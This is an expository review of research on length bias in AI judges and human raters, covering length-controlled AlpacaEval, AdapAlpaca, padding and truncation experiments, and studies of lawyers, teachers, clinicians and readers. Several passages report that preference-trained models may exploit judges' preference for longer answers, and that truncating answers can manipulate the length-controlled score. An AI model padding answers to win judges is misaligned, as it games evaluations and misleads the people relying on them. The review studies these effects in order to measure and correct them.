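A positive score doesn't prove that the judge favours length more than people do. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 60 pairs out of 100, the judge also chooses it in 60, and they agree on 70 pairs. The judge disagrees with 15 of the 60 human choices of a longer answer (25%) and 15 of the 40 choices of a shorter one (37.5%). Its bias score is 0.125, although it picks the longer answer exactly as often as people do. GPT-4's score is well above that, which suggests it prefers length more than the human labellers did, but poorer agreement with people would also raise the score. Saito and colleagues point out that the measure also treats a one-word difference in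 length the same as a 300-word difference.

### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

AlpacaEval puts 805 instructions to the model under test and to a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the raw win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what that win rate would be if the two models' answers were equally long. They fitted this regression to the judge's choices:

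P(m beats b) = σ( (θm − θb) + φ · tanh[(length of m − length of b) / s] + (ψm − ψb) · γx )

Here m is the tested model, b is the baseline and σ is the logistic function. The first term measures how well the model does apart from length. In the second term, s is the standard deviation of the differences in length, and tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so a huge difference counts for little more than a large one. The third term adjusts for the instruction x, where γx is its difficulty for the baseline and each ψ measures how much a model's chances depend on that difficulty.

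The team estimates the difficulties once, from all the models together, and then fits the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. Each model also gets its own length coefficient, φ, whereas Arena's style control uses one for all models. To get the controlled win rate, the team sets the length term to zero, calculates the win probability for each instruction and averages the results.

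Suppose a hypothetical model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, with θm − θb = −0.4 and φ = 0.8. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.6. The model is relatively weak at coding and relatively strong at writing stories.

| Instruction | Model term | Length term | Instruction term | Win rate with the length term | Win rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
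| Fix a program | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.5 | 43% | 29% |
| Write a story | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.5 | 67% | 52% |
| Average | | | | 55% | 41% |

The raw score puts this model ahead of the baseline and the controlled score puts it behind.

The regression estimates φ from the judge's choices, so it can be manipulated. Someone could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and leave intact only the good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the losses to the answers' short length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2% by adding a mild penalty on large values of φ.

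### Asking for more words or fewer

A developer can make a model's answers longer or shorter by adding a sentence to the prompt, without changing the model. Dubois and colleagues told several models to answer either "with as much detail as possible" or as concisely as possible while still giving all the necessary information.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
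|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw score moved by 41 points, while its length-controlled score moved by 10. Across the models, length control reduced the typical variation relative to a model's average score from about 25% to 10%.

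The correction did less for Claude 2.1, whose range narrowed only from 15 points to 12. Some of the remaining range may reflect real differences in content. Answers kept brief can leave out content that would have earned a better judgment, and a good measure should reflect that.

### Closer agreement with Arena

The main evidence for the correction is that it raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. But Arena's ranking came from votes that were not corrected for length, and those voters also leaned towards longer answers. If the judge and the voters valued length equally, correcting only the judge's preferences should have lowered the correlation.

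Suppose the judge and the voters differ only in how much credit they give for length. The rise would then imply that voters give length less than half the weight the judge does, because removing length completely brings the judge closer to voters only in that case. For example, if the judge gives 6 points per unit of length and voters give 2, the raw judge is off by 4 and the corrected judge, which gives none, is off by 2. If voters give 4 points instead, the raw judge is off by 2 and the corrected judge by 4.

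That is hard to reconcile with the crowdworkers' judgements. People chose the longer answer 14 points more often than chance, and the first AlpacaEval judge chose it 18 points more often than chance. Crowdworkers aren't Arena voters, and the answers were different, but the 4-point gap between people and judge is much smaller than the simplified case requires.

Models tuned to score well with AI judges may explain both findings. The biggest falls under length control were among open models that had gone through preference training. One Mistral model, which used DPO and picked the best of 16 candidate answers, averaged 2,616 characters per answer. Its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and it dropped eight places. Claude 3 Opus, which averaged 1,388 characters, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Dubois and colleagues think open models may have exploited the judge's preference for length. A judge that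 favors length only slightly more than people do on ordinary answers can still be easy to exploit, because a developer can keep adding text that the judge rewards and voters don't. Those models may also have learned wording or formatting that the judge favors, and a correction for length would remove some of that advantage if it came with longer answers.

The kind of question may matter as well. AlpacaEval's instructions are fairly simple, while Arena's visitors ask whatever they like. Extra length could affect models' relative scores more on one set of questions than on the other, even if the same person judged both.

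The rise could also be partly luck. Its bootstrap p-value was 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and a separate check didn't reproduce it. *WildBench* (Lin, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 models' AlpacaEval scores with their Arena ratings on hard English prompts. The rank correlation was 0.960 with raw win rates and 0.924 with length-controlled ones. Among the top six models, however, the Pearson correlation rose with length control, from 0.865 to 0.892. Both samples are small.

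WildBench has its own AI judge and a simpler correction, which turns a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters. Lin and colleagues found that 500 characters worked best, but even that setting made almost no difference to how well the judge matched Arena voters. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.973 to 0.976, and the rank correlation fell from 0.978 to 0.974.

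A fairer test would compare length-controlled judgements with length-controlled votes, which Arena's style control later made possible.

### A direct comparison with people

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, the final version of their paper on 14 preference datasets, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the same pairs of answers as AlpacaEval. The 25 raters were professionals or researchers with expertise in language models. GPT-4 answered each question under instructions to be concise, to be detailed, or to be detailed, relevant and logical. The raters compared each answer with AlpacaEval's usual reference answer.

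| Instruction to GPT-4 | People's win rate | Judge's raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw judge was closer to the human raters in every row, and also in all six comparisons with answers from Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. The raters favored GPT-4's concise answers even less than the judge did. These results show no sign that the judge valued length more than the raters did.

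Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. The table alone can't establish that, because the length-controlled score estimates how answers of equal length would compare, whereas the raters saw answers of unequal length. AdapAlpaca, the benchmark Hu and colleagues built to match lengths in advance, provides a better standard. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each question, one in each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and each tested answer is compared with the reference in its own band. On this benchmark, people gave the three kinds of answer win rates of 29.6%, 56.0% and 58.9%. The length-controlled scores differ from these figures by about 6, 2 and 10 points, far less than they differ from the raw human figures. AdapAlpaca's own judge came within about a point of the human win rate each time.

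### Length as a carrier of information

To support their view that longer answers win because they contain more information, Hu and colleagues divide an answer's quality into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. The team measures it by conditional entropy, which is how much information the text adds beyond the instruction.

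To test the idea, they repeated GPT-4's answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information. The judge preferred the original. Answers filled with broad, unrelated detail also clearly lost. When they asked for more or less detail without asking for worse answers, answers with more information mass won more often.

This is evidence that the judge doesn't simply reward word count, but triple repetition is an obvious defect, and ordinary padding is harder to spot. Weaker judges have missed even crude repetition. Saito and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers lengthened answers to list questions by repeating items. The repetition fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 more than 90% of the time and GPT-4 less than 10% of the time.

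The theory is also difficult to refute. GPT-4's win rate against the usual reference rose from 21% for answers of up to 200 words to 71% for those of 600–800 words, then fell to 67% in the longest band, even though measured information was still rising. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, such as poorer consistency. Without a separate measure of desirability, they could give the same explanation whenever a more informative answer loses.

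An AI judge that favours informative answers can prefer a more informative answer that is wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examines AI judges of answers about images and measures their preference for informative answers separately from their preference for long ones. In the original data, the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the share of such pairs was raised to 50%, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

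AdapAlpaca also estimates how much length adds to the measured benefit of preference training. Hu and colleagues tested TÜLU 2 models before and after DPO, which lengthened their answers by 39% to 45%.

| Model size | Gain from DPO, usual reference | Gain from DPO, length-matched reference |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13 billion parameters | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
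| 70 billion parameters | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Against the matched references, 68% to 84% of the gain remains when measured in percentage points. But all the models start from a higher score against these references, and an extra point is easier to gain at 10% than at 4%. In log-odds, the scale the regressions use, only 53% to 67% remains. The matching is also rough, since references in the 200–400 band average 355 words, while the models' answers after DPO averaged 267 to 283. By this judge's standards, DPO made the answers better as well as longer, and length accounted for perhaps a third to a half of the apparent improvement.

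### Padding answers and cutting them short

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) separated length from content by altering the answers. For 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer and then an expansion that was supposed to add elaboration but no new facts. An ideal judge would call these pairs ties. For another 25 questions, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete.

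The bias score below is the share of expansion pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

| Judge | Bias on expansions | Bias when asked to reason step by step | Preferred the complete answer to the cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
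| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

All five judges identified the more complete answer, but Llama and the two Gemini models also tended to reward padding. Soumik reads Claude's score of −0.12 as a preference for concise answers, but that score amounts to six pairs out of 50, and its sign flipped when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Asking for such reasoning did not reduce the preference for length.

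The expansions were also flawed, since 16 of the 50 came out shorter than the originals. Soumik kept them and scored each pair by whichever answer was actually longer. In those 16 pairs the longer answer is the original, so a preference for it isn't a preference for padding. No people judged the length pairs, so the experiment can't show whether length sways these judges more than it sways human raters. Soumik did compare judges with people on formatting, using two annotators and 30 pairs. The annotators preferred the version with headings and bullet points 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

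Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, and later judges may behave differently. The task also matters. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), an AI judge's scores barely correlated with length (0.15 or less), and GPT-5's much longer answers did not score higher.

### The case against correcting for length

The main objection, as with Arena's style control, is that length can make an answer better, so the correction can remove credit the answer deserved. Saito and colleagues borrowed their bias measure from research on fairness, where a trait such as gender or race should not affect the outcome. They note that verbosity is different because a judge should take it into account.

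Dubois and colleagues defend the correction on practical grounds. The original AlpacaEval did not correct for length because the crowdworkers had similar biases. Once it became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their scores by making models wordier, and the team doubts human raters would have rewarded that much extra length. A benchmark is a poor guide to which model is better if asking a model for more detail raises its score by 14 points. The team also acknowledges that equal length is a simplifying assumption.

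The raw win rate better predicts which answers people will choose as written, at least in the study by Hu and colleagues, while the length-controlled rate is better for comparing models whose developers might have inflated answer length. Neither rate measures how much of the extra length under RLHF people wanted, because φ, like Arena's length coefficient, can't separate useful content from padding.

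The AlpacaEval leaderboard has not changed since 27 December 2024 and includes no frontier models from 2025 or 2026, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide. The maintainers added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, but its scores aren't comparable with the published ones. Although the leaderboard is out of date, *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for over-long answers, still cites both length-controlled win rates and AdapAlpaca as ways to reduce length bias in AI judges.

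## Rater experiments that change an answer's length on purpose

Longer AI answers usually also have more content, so votes and AI judgements can't show whether raters are rewarding the length or the content. Some researchers have therefore deliberately varied the length of answers and asked people to judge the results. It is difficult to change the length without changing something else raters might care about.

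### Lawyers who judged the same pairs twice

In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of grading legal work: scoring it against a checklist and choosing between two pieces. They took 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or drafting counterarguments to a brief, from a collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels, asking for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. Practising lawyers then made 1,530 choices between answers from different levels.

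The lawyers chose the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time. But that answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, and excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. It is therefore impossible to tell from their choices whether the lawyers recognised better work or picked the longer document.

The researchers then reversed which answer was longer. They kept the excellent answer exactly as it was and had Claude write the weaker one again, with the same quality instructions and a target length of

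T = 2 × (length of the excellent answer) − (length of the old weaker answer)

If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 500, the new target was 1,500, so the weaker answer went from 500 words shorter to 500 words longer. The team accepted a new version only if it came within 5% of the target and was longer than the excellent answer. Twelve of the original lawyers then made 300 judgements on pairs they had judged before, with the new version in place of the original weaker answer.

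| Excellent answer compared with | Judgements | Excellent answer's win rate before | Win rate after | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

With the lengths reversed, the answer that Claude had written to a lower standard won more than half the time.

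### How much of the lead came from length

Yang and colleagues divide the excellent answer's original lead into two parts. L is the number of points it gains from being the longer answer, and Q is its advantage from everything else. They assume that reversing the lengths turns the gain L into an equal loss and leaves Q alone:

win rate before = 50 + Q + L = 70.3

win rate after = 50 + Q − L = 43.7

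Half the difference between the two win rates gives L = 13.3 points. Their average, 57.0%, is Q = 7.0 points above 50%. On this account, about 66% of the original 20.3-point lead came from length. If two answers differed only in length, the longer one would win about 63% of the time.

The estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval is 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and 0.7 to 13.2 for Q. Length's share of the lead could therefore be between about 44% and 94%. The intervals account for differences between the 12 lawyers but not for many judgements being about the same task, so the real uncertainty may be greater.

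The assumption that only length changed is also doubtful. Claude had to write many more words on the same task, and some of them may have added analysis that the lawyers valued. The split would count that improvement as an effect of length. If the added analysis was worth 10 points to the weaker answer, for example, L would fall to about 8 points and Q would rise to 12. If Claude instead rambled to reach its target, the new answer got worse, and L would be higher than 13.3. The researchers acknowledge that rewriting may have changed the quality in other ways. They could have measured this by having Claude rewrite some weaker answers at their original length, but they report no such comparison.

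Another problem is that the reversal keeps the length gap the same in words but not in proportion. In the example above, the excellent answer is at first twice as long as its rival, but the rewritten rival is only one and a half times as long as the excellent answer. If lawyers respond to proportions, length helped the excellent answer more at first than it hurt it later. Redoing the split for the intermediate pairs with the logarithm of the length ratio, using the typical ratio of 1.99, raises L from 15.8 to about 20 points.

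The original judgements add a puzzle, because the size of the difference in length made no detectable difference to the lawyers' choices (p = 0.206):

| Difference in length (words) | Share of choices for the higher-level answer |
|---|---|
| 3–337 | 64.0% |
| 337–595 | 67.1% |
| 596–961 | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 | 65.7% |

If each extra word made an answer slightly more likely to win, the higher-level answer should have won most often in the bottom row. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have responded to which answer was longer rather than by how much. Assuming that longer work is more thorough would produce that pattern, but so would extra content that became less useful as answers grew, or readers who lost patience with an answer 1,000 words longer than its rival. By contrast, *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of models in several languages, found that among answers of up to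 300 words, people's preference for the longer one strengthened as the gap in length grew, then weakened once the gap passed 100 words. The researchers suspect that some of the longest answers contained gibberish. Neither set of figures comes from a controlled change in length.

The lawyers may have used a rule of thumb because they were working quickly, and the researchers mention favouring longer answers as a possible shortcut. Half of the lawyers' comparisons took less than two minutes, while scoring one answer with a checklist took a median of 4.7 minutes. However, the lawyers compared the same three answers in three different pairs, so they didn't have to read everything afresh each time.

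The checklists also suggest that the three levels differed less in quality than their names imply. When lawyers scored the answers against a checklist, the higher-level answer scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. This is close to the split's figure of 57.0% for choices with length balanced out. Most of the real difference between the levels may have been length, but the checklists may also have missed qualities that lawyers recognise when they see two answers together.

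### Long answers with errors against short ones without

An earlier experiment, Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2023), varied both length and errors. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, and corrected by hand any answers that didn't follow the instructions. Six versions had about 100 words and six had about 50. At each length, one version was correct, three contained factual errors of increasing seriousness, one had spelling mistakes and one had bad grammar.

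Wu and Aji recruited 377 crowdworkers in the United States, who chose the better of two answers or called a tie. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which each competitor starts at 1,000 and gains points by winning.

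| Version of the answer | Crowd: 100 words | Crowd: 50 words | Experts: 100 words | Experts: 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

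Both groups rated the longer version higher in every row. The crowdworkers even rated long answers with several major errors (1025) above short answers with none (970). One of the answers with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. The experts, by contrast, rated the short correct answers well above the long ones with major errors.

The correct answers give the fairest test of length, since neither version contains an error. In the other rows, the short version packs about as many mistakes into half the words, so a rater has another reason to mark it down. If one answer's rating is d points higher than another's, the Elo formula gives its expected share of wins, with ties counting as half:

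share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The crowd rated the longer correct answer 121 points above the shorter one, which implies a 67% chance of preferring the longer one. The experts' ratings imply a 68% chance.

Even these two answers differ in quality, because the 100-word one has room for more advice than the 50-word one. Wu and Aji expected judges to favour the longer text because "the level of detail" was one of the scoring criteria. They still consider the preference undesirable, because it can outweigh accuracy.

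They then asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. Applying the formula to those ratings gives the longer correct answer these expected shares of wins over the shorter one:

| What the judges assessed | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 67% | 68% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 63% | 69% | 56% |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 79% | 90% |
| Language | 54% | 56% | 78% |

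Both groups of people rated the longer answer as more accurate, even though neither answer contained a factual error. Of the results in this experiment, this is the hardest to explain by useful content, because covering more can make an answer more helpful but should not make it more accurate. It suggests that length, or the detail that comes with it, improved the raters' general impression, which then raised their accuracy ratings. Some raters may also have counted a missing point as an inaccuracy.

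GPT-4 came much closer than people did to rating the two correct answers as equally accurate, but it favoured the longer one far more strongly on overall quality. Some of that gap reflects people's less consistent choices. They called more ties, and the crowd and the experts agreed with each other only slightly more than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement). Inconsistent choices shrink the measured difference between answers, so people's preference for the longer answer may be stronger than these percentages indicate.

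Wu and Aji report that the experts were the least biased towards longer texts, based on how often each group chose them. The ratings don't fit this well, because the gap between long and short texts is wider for the experts than for the crowd in five of the six rows. With only 200 expert comparisons and no margins of error, we can't tell which group cared more about length.

### Teachers who preferred the shorter essay

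Research on school essays shows that people don't always reward length, and that matching texts for quality can give a misleading result. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) used essays written in English by secondary-school students in Germany and Switzerland for a standard language test. Two trained raters had scored each essay from 0 to 5. The researchers chose 45 essays on which both raters agreed, five for each combination of three scores and three lengths. Eighty-four trainee teachers then each graded nine essays, one from each combination.

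| Trained raters' score | Short essays (up to 261 words) | Medium essays | Long essays (319 words or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |

The figures in the table are the trainees' average grades. The trainees gave short essays higher grades overall, and the difference was largest among the weakest essays. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that language teachers learn to think of good writing as avoiding mistakes, and that a long weak essay has room for more mistakes.

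But the trained raters' scores may also have rewarded length. In a separate analysis of 2,389 essays, Fleckenstein and colleagues found that length accounted for 24% of the variation in those scores beyond what the students' English proficiency and background explained. If the trained raters gave every long essay an extra half point, a long essay that scored 3 would deserve only 2.5. A teacher with no length bias would then prefer a short essay that also scored 3.

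The experiment therefore shows that the trainees gave length less credit than the trained raters did, but it doesn't show which group was right. Fleckenstein and colleagues side at least partly with the trained raters, because developing an argument takes space and a student who can write more in 30 minutes may be more fluent. Fluency is a poor reason to reward length in a chatbot's answers, since a chatbot can write 300 words as easily as 100. The same problem with matching would arise if researchers chose AI answers with equal human ratings and then looked for a length bias among other raters.

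### What equal quality would require

The least strict tests of length bias hold only the question constant. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) showed each participant a language model's answer and a human expert's accepted answer to the same question about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design circuits. A preference for one answer could come from its length, correctness or style. The study partly addresses this with separate questions about readability, redundancy and conciseness.

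Cutting a long answer doesn't isolate the effect of length either, because the extra text contains different kinds of material. For *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), two of the researchers labeled the content of 500 answers from ten language models. Additional information made up about 21% of the answers, explanations 11.5%, irrelevant material 18% and conversational phrases 5%. A shortened version might lose some of each, and a rater who prefers the original for its explanations isn't showing a length bias.

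A counterfactual pair is two versions of one answer that differ in a single feature. *ConCISE* (2025) created such pairs by having GPT-4o add filler and repetition to answers about recently updated Wikipedia pages while preserving every fact. The pairs suit a test of length bias well, but the three human raters judged which answer was more concise, not which they preferred. Soumik also asked for expansions without new facts, but only AI judges compared those pairs.

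Repetition is a useful test because it lengthens a text without adding information. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) inserted repetition into texts and told raters to consider redundant information when scoring fluency. Neither the human annotators nor GPT-3.5 followed that instruction. After discussing it with the annotators, the researchers concluded that repetition is common and easy to ignore.

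If raters reward extra facts and don't penalise repetition, a policy trained on their choices could learn to add padding even though no rater wanted it.

Citations sometimes overstate the evidence on answers with equal content. *AudioJudge* (2025), which tests AI judges of speech, states that humans prefer longer responses "when content is otherwise equal" and cites *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*. But the human data in the cited paper are existing labels on pairs of conversations whose content could differ. *AudioJudge* itself found that every AI judge tended to favour the longer response in pairs that people had rated as ties. That shows a length preference in the judges that was absent from those human ratings, although tied responses can still differ in content.

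The studies compare as follows:

| Study | What stayed the same | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When LLMs Over-Answer* | The question | Readability, redundancy and conciseness | Can't isolate length |
| Fleckenstein and colleagues | Essay topic and trained raters' score | Quality from 0 to 5 | Shorter essays scored higher |
| Yang and colleagues | Task, model and quality instructions | Which answer was better | Longer answer gained about 13 points |
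| Wu and Aji, correct answers | Question and absence of errors | Which answer was better | Longer answer expected to win 67% to 68% |
| *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* | The text, apart from added repetition | Fluency | Raters did not mark repetition down as instructed |
| *ConCISE* | The facts | Conciseness | No measure of preference |

The padded and repetitive texts come closest to keeping the content equal, but people in those two studies weren't asked which version they preferred. Among the experiments that did ask for a preference, the correct answers in Wu and Aji are the closest to equal quality, though the longer one still had more room for advice. The lawyers' experiment doesn't need equally good answers, because it reverses the lengths and averages over both directions, but it does assume that rewriting the answers didn't change their quality. In these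 two experiments, the longer answer won roughly 63% to 68% of otherwise comparable pairs. Neither involved a reward model, so raters favoured the longer answer, or something that came with it, before any training could magnify the preference.

Two answers with identical facts might still differ in quality. Padding takes time to read, so a rater who values that time should choose the shorter answer, and an even split could mean that raters gave some credit for length. But an explanation that adds no new fact can still help someone who didn't follow the first one. Testing whether two answers are equally good therefore requires a measure other than preference, such as whether people catch an answer's mistakes. Friedman (2026) studied this for responses of different lengths in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*.

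## Whether longer answers serve the people who read them

To test whether longer answers help readers, some researchers have measured how well readers tell correct answers from wrong ones. A longer explanation gives readers more to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people in the United States answers from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Sixty people judged GPT-3.5's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, another 60 judged PaLM 2's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, and the remaining 59 judged GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions.

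The team had the model present the same answer at three lengths and with three levels of certainty, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". Each participant saw 40 questions, with one version of the answer to each. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest versions, about nine words, stated the answer and the level of certainty but gave no reasons.

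People trusted an answer more when its explanation was longer. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference, was 25 for long explanations against short ones and over 100 for short ones against no reasons. It doesn't measure how much trust rose.

The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The team measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a random correct answer as more likely to be right than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Readers' average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence of no difference.

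Much of the additional text was repetitive. In one example, two carts collide and stick together, and a long explanation keeps repeating that they end up with the same velocity. The prompts also specified which answer the model should explain, so a wrong answer often came with arguments in its favour.

The participants were also poorly equipped to check those arguments. After rating the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, they answered the question themselves, and 82% of the time they picked the same answer as the model. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Specialists might learn more from a long explanation, although participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly did no better than the rest.

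A few accurate words about certainty helped more than extra sentences. In the main experiment, Steyvers and colleagues assigned phrases such as "I am sure" without regard to the model's confidence, which probably kept the AUC low at every length. When they kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, the AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for other participants who saw ordinary explanations.

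The team suggests that RLHF may be partly responsible for overly convincing answers, because people prefer detailed explanations and models learn from their choices. The experiment doesn't test that, since nobody chose between a long and a short version, but it does offer a plausible reason why raters might favor longer answers. A rater who can't check two answers may trust the longer one more, which would fit Wu and Aji's finding that people judged the longer of two correct answers to be more accurate.

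### Spotting a wrong conclusion

Friedman tested how well 24 professionals, mostly from the United States and Britain, could detect errors in AI answers. They read 15 critical-thinking questions, each with an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion from GPT-5, and judged whether the output was correct. Friedman planted errors in seven of the outputs by changing the conclusion but not the reasoning. The outputs ranged from 42 to 150 words and were grouped into thirds by length.

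| Length of output | Participants rejected a wrong output (95% interval) | Participants accepted a correct output (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13 to 42) | 72% (53 to 85) |
| Medium | 54% (36 to 71) | 81% (72 to 88) |
| Long | 31% (17 to 49) | 80% (54 to 93) |

These are estimates from a regression, and Friedman takes them as a sign that medium-length outputs may be a "sweet spot".

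The evidence for that is thin, because the intervals are wide and overlap. If the estimates are treated as independent, the medium outputs' lead over the short ones is barely significant by the usual test, and their lead over the long ones falls just short of significance. There were also only seven wrong outputs, or little more than two per length on average. No question appeared at more than one length, so the errors in the medium outputs may have been easier to spot. The regression allows for differences in difficulty between questions, but there were too few questions to estimate those differences well.

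People who can detect errors should also accept correct outputs more often than wrong ones. By these estimates, participants accepted 75% of wrong short outputs and 72% of correct ones, so they showed no ability to tell them apart. They accepted 46% of wrong medium outputs and 81% of correct ones, and for long outputs the figures were 69% and 80%. Even at medium length, they rejected only 54% of wrong outputs, compared with the 50% that a coin toss would reject.

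The planted errors should have made long explanations more useful in this study than in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, where the explanation often argued for the wrong answer. In this study, the reasoning contradicted the conclusion, and several participants noticed. Longer reasoning gives readers more chances to notice the contradiction, but also more to read before they reach it. The study didn't record reading time, so it can't separate those effects. Even its longest outputs were short compared with many chatbot answers.

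### Clinicians' choices and their own safety scores

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' preferences between answers to medical questions with their safety scores for the same answers. More than 700 clinicians in over 28 countries made 26,804 choices between two answers without knowing which models had written them. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or −2 counted as a failure.

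The answers the clinicians preferred were systematically longer than the ones they rejected. Like the lawyers in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the clinicians were judging work in their own field, so expertise doesn't seem to prevent people from choosing longer answers.

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor guide to safety. The model that clinicians preferred most, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. Llama 3.3 70B failed in only 6.8% but ranked second to last in preference among the 12 models listed. But the models answered different mixes of questions, and some also had to interpret images such as heart traces, so these figures aren't directly comparable.

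The paper also reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and the harmlessness failure rate, but the preference scores and failure rates it lists for the 12 models give only about −0.06. On those figures, preference was almost unrelated to safety, which is a weaker finding than clinicians favouring the more dangerous models.

Individual choices fit the safety scores much better. For about 5,200 comparisons, the researchers checked whether the chosen answer had received a higher score than its rival from the same clinician:

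| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Both scored the same | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When clinicians scored two answers differently for accuracy, they chose the more accurate one about 97% of the time. For harmlessness, the figure was 93%. The researchers emphasise the large share of choices with no safety advantage, but most of those were ties, so the clinician had to decide on other grounds. If length decided a tie, it did not override the clinician's own view of which answer was safer.

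That agreement may be somewhat inflated, because the same person scored the answers and said which one they preferred. A clinician impressed by a long, well-organised answer might also have scored it higher for accuracy.

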